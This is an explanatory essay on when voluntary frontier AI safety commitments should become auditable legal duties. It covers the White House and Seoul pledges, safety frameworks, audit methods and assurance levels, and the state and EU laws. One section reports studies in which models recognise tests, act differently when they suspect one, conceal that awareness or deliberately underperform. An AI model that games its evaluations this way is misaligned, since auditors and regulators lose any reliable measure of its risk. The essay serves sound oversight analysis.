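# When AI Safety Commitments Should Move from Voluntary Guidance to Auditable Obligations

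## Voluntary AI safety commitments and what it means to make them binding

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies about how they will test, secure and release their most capable models. No law requires a company to make or keep these promises. They mostly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. US laws and bills usually set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each made one set of promises to governments in 2023 and another in 2024, and each has also published its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

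Legislators have begun to write parts of these promises into law. Conversion means turning a voluntary commitment into an auditable obligation, a legal duty precise enough that an independent party with access to the evidence can say whether the company met it. People who agree that conversion should happen still disagree about when, partly because of what the companies originally promised.

### What the companies promised

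On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies would attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and have outside experts do the same. They would guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, share information about risks with governments and each other, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model.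 The last two commitments, which are looser, are to prioritise research on societal risks and to build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other models then on the market.

The White House called the voluntary commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but neither side set a date. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies had not said how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. Ee and O'Brien also left open whether the commitments would help or hinder regulation. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but the reporters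 O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that nobody had specified who would do the auditing.

The second set went further on that release decision. On 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, with sixteen signatories from several countries, including Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks become intolerable unless reduced, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If the company could not do so, it would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model at all.

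The signatories kept considerable discretion. Each sets its own thresholds, taking advice from governments "as appropriate". Each may change its approach as the science develops, provided it explains the change publicly, and each may withhold commercially sensitive details. They affirmed that they would use both internal and external red-teaming and encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. But they promised only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in checking the framework and whether the company follows it.

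### The usual form of a safety framework

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025 there were twelve frameworks, according to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

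Most voluntary AI safety commitments rest on a conditional rule that if a model reaches capability X, safeguard Y must be in place. The company names the capability in advance, tests its models for it, and requires the safeguard if the tests find it. Depending on how dangerous X is, the safeguard must be in place before release or earlier, during development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to capability thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI does not deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a model at this threshold, whether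 or not it plans a release.

Not every framework follows the pattern. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework had none of these. All twelve described some deployment safeguards and some form of oversight, which can be internal to the company.

The conditional rule is weakest where it depends on judging whether a model "reaches" a threshold. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects researchers' criticisms of the early frameworks. A prominent criticism was that the frameworks were vague, so reasonable observers could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. The paper cites a better standard from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, under which a threshold should rest on specific,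 testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it.

Better drafting may not be enough to make safety commitments auditable. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its framework after two and a half years of use and reported that its capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. An outside auditor in 2025 would have had the same difficulty determining the risk.

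### Soft law and hard law

The guidance, codes and pledges described so far are all soft law, which means they have no legal force. Hard law binds the people and companies it covers, and a regulator or court can enforce it.

Voluntary commitments can have some legal effect even before legislation makes them binding. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points out that courts hearing a negligence case often look at what similar companies normally do. Once a voluntary practice is common in the industry, a judge may therefore treat a company's failure to follow it as evidence of carelessness. Wildeford also describes how soft law often becomes hard law. Single companies write policies, governments broker shared pledges, and the workable parts become industry practice. Legislators then codify that practice if too few companies follow it or if it proves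 insufficient. Aviation safety developed this way over decades.

Until a legislature acts, a company can abandon a pledge at any time. Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and dropped that commitment in early 2025. Wildeford allows that the change may have been merited, which is the usual argument for keeping commitments flexible. But competition also gives companies a reason to abandon their pledges, because they know that they will lose ground if they keep a costly promise while their rivals drop theirs.

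### Binding and checkable

The question of whether safety commitments should become binding involves two changes, either of which can happen without the other. A commitment can become binding, so that breaking it has legal consequences. It can also become checkable, so that someone outside the company can find out whether the company kept it.

A voluntary commitment can be precise enough to check without being binding. Anthropic's framework called for evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had completed the latest round three days late. Anyone with the dates could see that it had missed the deadline, but no law held it to the interval. Anthropic alone decided to lengthen the interval to six months in the new version of the framework, on the sensible ground that rushed testing is poorer testing.

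Taking the two properties together gives four combinations, and all of them exist.

Whether a commitment can be checked depends more on the individual clause than on the agreement as a whole. The eighth White House commitment, to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems to help address society's greatest challenges", is not binding, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would show a company had broken it. The sixth commitment in the same document can be checked, because anyone can look up whether a company published a report on a new model.

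Voluntary commitments can include outside audits. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's safety controls work. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump called the accord morally binding, but that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

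California's SB 53 is the reverse case, a legal duty without required independent verification of compliance. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The state can act against a developer that breaks its own framework, but someone has to notice the violation first, and the law does not require an outside audit to detect it.

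An audited legal duty is both legally binding and independently checked. Illinois has enacted one in SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Listed companies have a similar duty to publish their financial accounts and pay an independent firm to examine them.

### The steps from guidance to a power to stop a release

Governments can take several steps between relying on unenforced pledges and giving a regulator the power to block a product, and much of the argument about "binding rules" is about which of these steps they should take.

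1. Guidance. A public body describes good practice and companies may ignore it. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST is of this kind.
2. Published promise. A company states what it will do, as in the White House and Seoul commitments. Breaking the promise costs it reputation, provided that somebody is paying attention.
3. Required publication. The law obliges a developer to publish a safety framework but leaves the content largely to the developer. A regulator can easily establish whether the document exists.
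4. Duty to follow one's own framework. The published text now binds its author. A developer that promised little owes little, so this step rewards cautious drafting.
5. Compliance audit. An independent party gets access to records and staff, and checks whether the developer did what its framework says. A developer with a weak framework can pass.
6. Adequacy assessment. An outsider judges whether the framework, even if the developer follows it perfectly, reduces the risk enough. This needs an agreed idea of "enough", which a compliance audit can do without.
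7. Power to stop a release. A public authority can forbid a developer to put a model on the market, as medicines regulators can with a drug. In Seoul the companies promised to exercise a version of this power over themselves.

Requiring a company to publish its framework and follow it makes its promise more binding. The compliance audit checks whether the company does what it promised. The adequacy assessment goes further, because somebody other than the company judges what risk is acceptable. Some developers say they want this. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that third parties overseeing all relevant frontier developers would probably be the best judges of which safety arguments are adequate. It adds that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, because pausing while others continue may only give the least careful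 developers the lead.

Anthropic's own arrangements for outside review have been much narrower. Under the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, an independent party had to review a risk report only if the model was "highly capable" and the company judged the report "significantly redacted". The research organisation GovAI described the first condition as a very high bar in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In April Anthropic also authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, to request such reviews.

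Governments do not have to take the steps in order. The White House accord went straight to outside auditors without imposing a legal duty. One reason to put publication early, though, is that auditors need claims to test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for independent scrutiny of the leading developers, recommends detailed transparency rules partly so that companies make significant claims "that merit verification in the first place".

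### Why the timing is disputed

A legislature that makes a commitment binding too early may fix bad criteria in law, but if it waits too long, it may act only after the harm has occurred. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call this the "evidence dilemma": AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's 2023 capability levels into a statute, for example, auditors would now be certifying compliance with thresholds that Anthropic itself found too ambiguous to settle the cases that mattered. Wildeford illustrates the danger of waiting with the Austin Dam, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. Regulators can learn from a disaster only if it is small enough, and Wildeford doubts that this will hold for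 AI. Waiting also does not reliably produce better criteria. Bengio and colleagues found that testing before release had become harder over the previous year because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a legislature that waits for firm evidence could end up with weaker tests than it had at the start.

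## How an auditor checks a safety commitment

An auditor compares what a company did with a stated standard, then reports the result to people who cannot see the evidence themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides a simple example. The company publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months and promises to share the final, unredacted version with at least 200 employees. Outsiders cannot tell whether it keeps this promise. An auditor with access to the company's records could find out fairly quickly, but audits of promises that are harder to check can go wrong at any step.

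### The steps of an audit

The auditor first decides which claim to check. A correct finding can still mislead if readers take it to cover more than the auditor examined, a mistake that *Frontier AI Auditing* calls an abstraction error. For instance, an auditor may find good controls on a company's best-known product, and readers may assume the finding also covers the company's internal research models, which have wider permissions. A finding can also become outdated when the company relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

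The auditor then needs criteria that define what counts as keeping the promise. "Sharing" a risk report could mean emailing it to 200 people or putting it in a folder that 200 people can open. If nobody settles which meaning applies in advance, the company can argue for whichever one it satisfies. Anthropic met this problem when it reviewed its own compliance in 2024. It had changed the tasks in one of its tests and found that its policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first.

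*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to turn a framework into criteria a reviewer can use. The cheapest is to grade each sentence as written, which leaves a lot to the reviewer's interpretation. The second is for the company or a hired firm to translate each commitment into controls, which are specific measures that the reviewer marks as present or absent. For example, a commitment to keep a model's safety case (the structured argument that it is safe) accurate after release might become five controls, including a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. Finance and technology companies already use controls widely, but a company that designs its own can choose ones it already meets. The third way is to grade the company's processes on a scale of maturity, from improvised to fully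 optimised.

The evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. Homewood and colleagues sort it into four tiers:

- structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes
- procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails
- operational evidence, such as staff interviews and observation of meetings
- technical evidence, such as test results, system logs and access to the models

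A distribution list and an access log would probably show whether the company kept its promise about 200 employees. A promise that a safeguard works needs technical evidence, which companies are most reluctant to hand over, with some reason. Homewood and colleagues cite an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access the stored data of Capital One, a bank. But a company can use confidentiality to hide a broken commitment, and employees may stay silent because they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a release. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the auditor count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

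Auditors need to be both competent and independent, and few candidates are clearly both. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms highly for compliance work and for handling secrets, but low for knowledge of frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models deeply but have no record of compliance reviews. The obvious remedy is to hire both, but that makes it less clear who is responsible for mistakes.

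Independence is harder to arrange, because the company usually chooses and pays its auditor, and the auditor wants to be hired again. In other fields, rules treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client supplies more than about 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that AI auditors may be unable to stay under such a limit because there are so few frontier developers. It recommends that lead auditors own no direct stake in the company, and that the industry urgently look for ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit.

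When auditors compare the evidence with the criteria, they may pass a company that broke its commitment, which creates false confidence, or fail one that kept it. They usually test a sample of controls, so they can miss a breach elsewhere. They also need to be free to report that the evidence is inconclusive, since otherwise a vague commitment or a missing record tends to result in a pass.

The auditor should report what they examined, what they left out and why, how confident they are in their conclusion, and what reservations remain. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the board, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report, and that the public receive a summary the auditor has confirmed is fair. Many technology companies disclose much less about their security audits. They advertise the certificate and keep the report confidential, so outsiders learn that a review took place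 but little about its findings.

A finding of noncompliance may have no consequences. Homewood and colleagues describe three possible responses: carry on, delay certain actions until the company has fixed the key problems, or delay them until it has fixed every problem. Under a voluntary commitment, the company makes this choice itself. It can also change the commitment, as Anthropic did when it lengthened the testing interval it had missed. A legal duty makes the most difference at this last step, because a regulator can then act on the auditor's finding whether or not the company agrees.

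### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

A compliance audit checks a company only against its own framework, so a company can pass one and still fail an adequacy assessment. Suppose a company promises that before releasing any new model, it will test whether the model helps with biological weapons, and it keeps the promise with a short quiz. A compliance auditor would pass the company because the test took place on time, but an adequacy assessor would reject the quiz because no model could fail it.

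Anthropic's current policy provides for both a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment. For the audit, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For the assessment, outside experts may review a risk report, judge the strength of its reasoning and say publicly where they disagree. Anthropic describes the assessment as an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it, and requires it only in the narrow circumstances described earlier.

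Compliance audits are possible sooner than adequacy assessments because the company has already written the criteria. The evidence is mostly records and interviews, which accountants and security auditors know how to examine. Adequacy assessments have no such criteria to start from. As of January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI, and few laws that set substantive standards.

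In *Show Your Work* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights uses this difference to defend the audit duty in Illinois. Industry groups called the duty premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or accepted safety standards. The Center replied that Illinois requires only a check against the developer's own framework, which does not depend on agreement about what is safe. That answers the objection about safety standards fairly well, but it answers the one about auditors less well, because even a modest audit needs a competent auditor.

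Compliance audits are feasible because they check a company against its own commitments, but this also makes them easy to pass. Suppose one company promises to delay a release if two outside experts object, while another promises to consider outside views where appropriate. If both release a model over the experts' objections, the first fails its audit and the second passes, although they behaved identically. Compliance audits therefore give companies more reason to write vague commitments, unless the law also sets minimum content for safety frameworks.

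Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of such loose commitments could become "mere box-ticking exercises". One of their remedies would take little effort. Reviewers would have to list every commitment that was too vague to test. A company could still pass, but readers would see how little the pass covered. The NYU Stern Center wants other states to set substantive standards for what a framework must contain. That would fix the problem more fully, but it would revive the disagreement about what is adequate.

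### Rewriting a vague promise so that an auditor can test it

Anthropic's 2025 framework said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Critics often quote this sentence because the company would comply with it whether or not it consulted outside experts.

The July 2026 version of the policy contains a somewhat firmer sentence about risk reports: "We will usually also seek feedback from trusted external parties with relevant expertise." An auditor still could not fail Anthropic on it. "Usually" sets no limit on the number of exceptions, so the company could consult nobody about its next report and call that an exception. Anthropic also decides who is "trusted", and "feedback" could be a short phone call after the report is finished.

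The first repair is to replace "usually" with a definite trigger:

> Before approving any risk report, we will seek feedback from external parties with relevant expertise.

An auditor could now identify a breach if the company consulted nobody. But a brief conversation with a business partner would still satisfy the sentence, so it also needs to specify who the experts are, what they receive, how long they have and what happens to their comments:

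> At least 14 days before the chief executive approves any risk report, we will send the complete draft to at least two outside experts. Each will have at least three years' experience testing AI models for dangers the report covers, and neither the experts nor their employers will own a stake in Anthropic. The chief executive will not approve the report until all the experts have commented in writing and every objection has a written answer. The published report will say whether any of them disagreed with our overall assessment of the risk.

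The numbers are examples, and a company or regulator could reasonably choose others. More importantly, each part of the commitment now corresponds to evidence that exists or should exist.

| Part of the promise | Evidence the auditor would examine | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts receive the complete draft 14 days before approval | Dated messages, the version sent, the signed approval | Only one recipient, missing sections, or a gap of less than 14 days |
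| The experts have relevant experience | Employment history and published work | An expert with less than three years of relevant testing |
| The experts are independent | Signed declarations and ownership records | A stake held by an expert or an expert's employer |
| The company answers objections before approval | Comments, replies and their dates, plus interviews with the experts | Approval before both sets of comments arrive, or an objection without a reply |
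| The public learns of disagreement | The published report beside the experts' comments | A disagreement that the report leaves out |

The auditor should speak to the experts directly, because the company's file could omit an awkward comment. If the company has no records, the auditor should report that it cannot confirm the company kept its promise. A well-drafted duty would also require the company to keep the records, so that losing them is itself a breach.

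Other parts of Anthropic's policy are already this precise. For example, a risk report must cover the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The quality of a judgement is harder to specify than a date or a headcount. Even under the rewritten promise, the chief executive could answer every objection and release the model anyway. Precision also has drawbacks. Homewood and colleagues point out that rigid controls can make it harder for a company to respond to new risks, and a fixed 14-day wait might delay an urgent warning. An emergency exception would help, as long as the company had to record each use and explain it to the auditor.

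### The levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion about a promise with very different degrees of confidence, because one may have spent three weeks with a public version of the model and the other a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible. At each higher level, auditors have more access and take less on trust from the company. Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI led the paper, with 47 co-authors from universities, policy institutes and organisations that test AI models, though not every author endorses every claim.

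| Level | Typical length | Main access | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with some safety filters switched off; a few internal documents and interviews | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training logs; unredacted safety documents, decision records and interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
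| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, processes and decisions; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout the computing systems, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

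At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is much weaker than concluding that the system cannot help. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. This can catch sloppy work, selective reporting of good results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined. An auditor at this level could confirm that the company followed its release rule for a particular model, which is roughly what a serious compliance audit requires. But at both AAL-1 and AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them,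 so a secret training run would probably go unnoticed.

AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment, and AAL-4, the highest level, is meant to catch even a well-funded company determined to cheat. The authors compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties and think the United States and China might eventually need it to check each other's compliance with shared safety rules. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

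Much of the research needed for the upper levels concerns completeness, meaning proof that the company has left out nothing important. An auditor can examine every document provided and still not know about a model that the company never mentioned. One proposal is to account for all of a company's computing power, so that a large hidden training run would leave a gap in the records. Another is to use cryptography to prove how a company trained a model without revealing trade secrets. Researchers have also tested secure systems that prevent the auditor from copying the model and the company from seeing the auditor's questions, but only on small models that are not in commercial use.

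The authors consider their cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates for the upper levels depend on investment that may not happen. The ordering of the levels is more useful than the numbers. It means, for example, that a law requiring "an independent audit" without specifying the depth might be satisfied by a few weeks of work that relies mainly on what the company says.

### What today's tests cannot establish

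Some safety claims depend on how a model behaves in tests, and models can often tell that they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about whether a record looked like a test, and combined the answers into a score. Given a random test record and a random real one, the models would score the test record higher 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best.

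Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, offers some evidence on whether they behave differently when they suspect one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models in the comparison also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. This is a correlation, and the episodes that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where the correct response might be to refuse, then carried out the unsafe instruction anyway. Suspicion therefore does not always lead to safer behaviour, but an auditor cannot assume that it has no effect.

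The auditor also cannot rely on a model to reveal that it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that in UK government testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer tests and disclosed its awareness more often.

A test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The model may behave well because it detects the test, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation matters. It may also hide an ability by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. A test that finds a dangerous capability is usually more informative than one that doesn't. If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test, the auditor knows that it can, unless it cheated on the task. A failed attempt is weaker evidence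 that it can't.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that greater transparency is no longer a remedy once a system can game its own evaluation, even if the overseer has the model's weights and training logs. Rost's evidence is his own ratings of six governance arrangements, which he offers as hypotheses. The research that Li and colleagues review gives some reason to think that access still helps. Researchers have found signs of test awareness inside models and have changed safety-related behaviour by suppressing or strengthening them. An auditor with this kind of access could rerun a test with the awareness suppressed and compare the results, which is impossible with ordinary queries alone. This is a practical argument for going beyond AAL-1, although the auditor might still miss some of the ways the model recognises a test.

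Most findings in a compliance audit remain valid despite this problem. An auditor can still establish whether the company ran its tests on time, gave the results to the right people and followed its release rule. Conditional rules about dangerous capabilities are harder to check, because the auditor can confirm that the company tested for a capability and acted on the result, but not that the model lacks the capability. The problem affects adequacy assessments more, because they depend more heavily on the test results.

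Auditors can at least report the uncertainty. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of test awareness was measured. An audit report could therefore state how the auditor tested for awareness, how often the model recognised the tests, and whether its behaviour changed when it did. An auditor could defend the conclusion that "the model did not show this capability in our tests, most of which it could recognise as tests", though this is much weaker than "the model is safe".

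## What current AI laws and agreements require, and from which dates

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires frontier developers to submit their safety frameworks to an outside auditor. Illinois will be the first state to require this, from January 2028. California already requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union imposes its own duties on the same companies and has had the power to fine them since August 2026. The White House accord provides for outside audits sooner than Illinois does, but it has no legal force.

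| Instrument | What is binding | Who checks | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents | State officials; no audit | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | State officials; no audit | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
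| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus an annual audit | An independent auditor whom the developer hires, and state officials | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Documentation for all such models; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
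| EU Code of Practice | Nothing by itself; signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act | The AI Office, and outside evaluators for some models | Published 10 July 2025 | None of its own |
| White House accord | Nothing | An external auditor whom the company hires, reporting to its board | Signed 29 September 2026; auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | None |

All three state laws cover frontier developers and reserve the heavier duties for large ones, meaning companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world. Only a few models exceed the computing threshold today. Analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than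 200 by 2030, although the revenue test will keep the number of companies with the heavier duties much lower.

The state laws also address only a narrow range of harms. "Catastrophic risk" means that a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only a few ways of contributing to such harm, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the developer's control. A company could therefore comply fully with all three laws even if its products harmed many people in separate incidents.

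### California and New York: enforceable frameworks without audits

California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main objection was that it selected models by their size and training cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. The veto is therefore weak evidence that audits in particular were premature.

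A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the requirement for a safety framework but dropped the one for an audit. The framework must cover a list of topics, but a large developer chooses most of the rules in it, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks them. The developer can change the rules if it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The law therefore holds a developer to its current framework, which may require less than an earlier version did.

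California does not require an audit, so it depends on other ways of discovering a breach. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and large developers must regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. These channels work best when something has gone visibly wrong or an employee is willing to speak. A company's framework could promise a two-week test before each release, and the company could stop after four days. If no incident followed and nobody complained, the attorney general might never have a reason to ask for the records.

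In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Newsom also signed SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo outside audits of child safety. California still does not require frontier developers to undergo audits for the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses.

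New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits, but that clause was removed during negotiations. New York amended the Act in 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes the amended Act as close to California's law in its definitions and structure. The clearest difference is New York's shorter deadline for reporting a critical incident, which is 72 hours. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the Act's coverage differently in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, reporting that it covers only models with computing costs above $100 million and sets the casualty threshold at 100 people. Those figures appear to predate the 2026 changes.

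### Illinois: the first audit duty

In May 2026, the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously and the state Senate passed it nearly unanimously, over the objections of industry trade groups. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Its sponsor, Senator Edly-Allen, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that the law was about putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

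The law takes effect in two stages. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must have a disclosure statement on file with the state before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. The statement lists the company's owners and contacts. Whistleblower protections begin on the same date. The duties to publish a framework, comply with it and have it audited begin on 1 January 2028, which gives companies and auditors almost eighteen months from the signing to prepare.

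A company that becomes a large developer later has less time before audits begin. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, its audit duty starts 90 days after it first qualifies. For example, a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 becomes a large developer at the start of 2029 and must begin annual audits around the start of April.

The law requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. These financial rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor.

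The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. It must also cover the developer's internal controls, the audit method and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

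The publication deadline is counted from the day the company receives the report. A developer that hires its auditor in early 2028 might receive the report that autumn and publish the summary by the end of the year. The public could wait well over two years after the signing to read the results of the first required audit. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, which would at least reveal missing records in time to start keeping them.

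It is less clear what the auditor will examine. Morrison Foerster describes a check of compliance with the law's framework requirements. Levi and colleagues describe a check of compliance with the Act's obligations generally and an assessment of internal controls. Crowell & Moring writes of audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds closer to an assessment of adequacy. The difference matters a good deal to a company with a weak framework, and the NYU Stern Center's defence of the law depends on the narrow reading.

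Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for audits in general, but none for frontier AI were detailed enough at the start of 2026. If that is still true in 2028, each auditor will have to devise much of the method alone, and two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company violates the Act if it fails to have an audit, breaks its own framework or makes false statements. The fines are small for the companies concerned, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that counts as large. It is also roughly what *Frontier AI Auditing* expects an audit at the second of its four levels to cost, so a company that thought only about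 money might neither gain nor lose much by skipping one audit. The published report may put more pressure on companies than the fine, especially if their customers and investors read it.

Illinois has also tried to protect its audit requirement from weaker federal rules. Like California and New York, it will let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that in Illinois that standard must require outside audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. A voluntary federal accord would probably not qualify, because it imposes no requirements.

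### The EU's duties and its Code of Practice

The EU reversed the usual order by setting binding duties first and then writing a voluntary code that explains how to meet them. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

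Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them (including by attacking them to find weaknesses), assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, so the Act covers more models.

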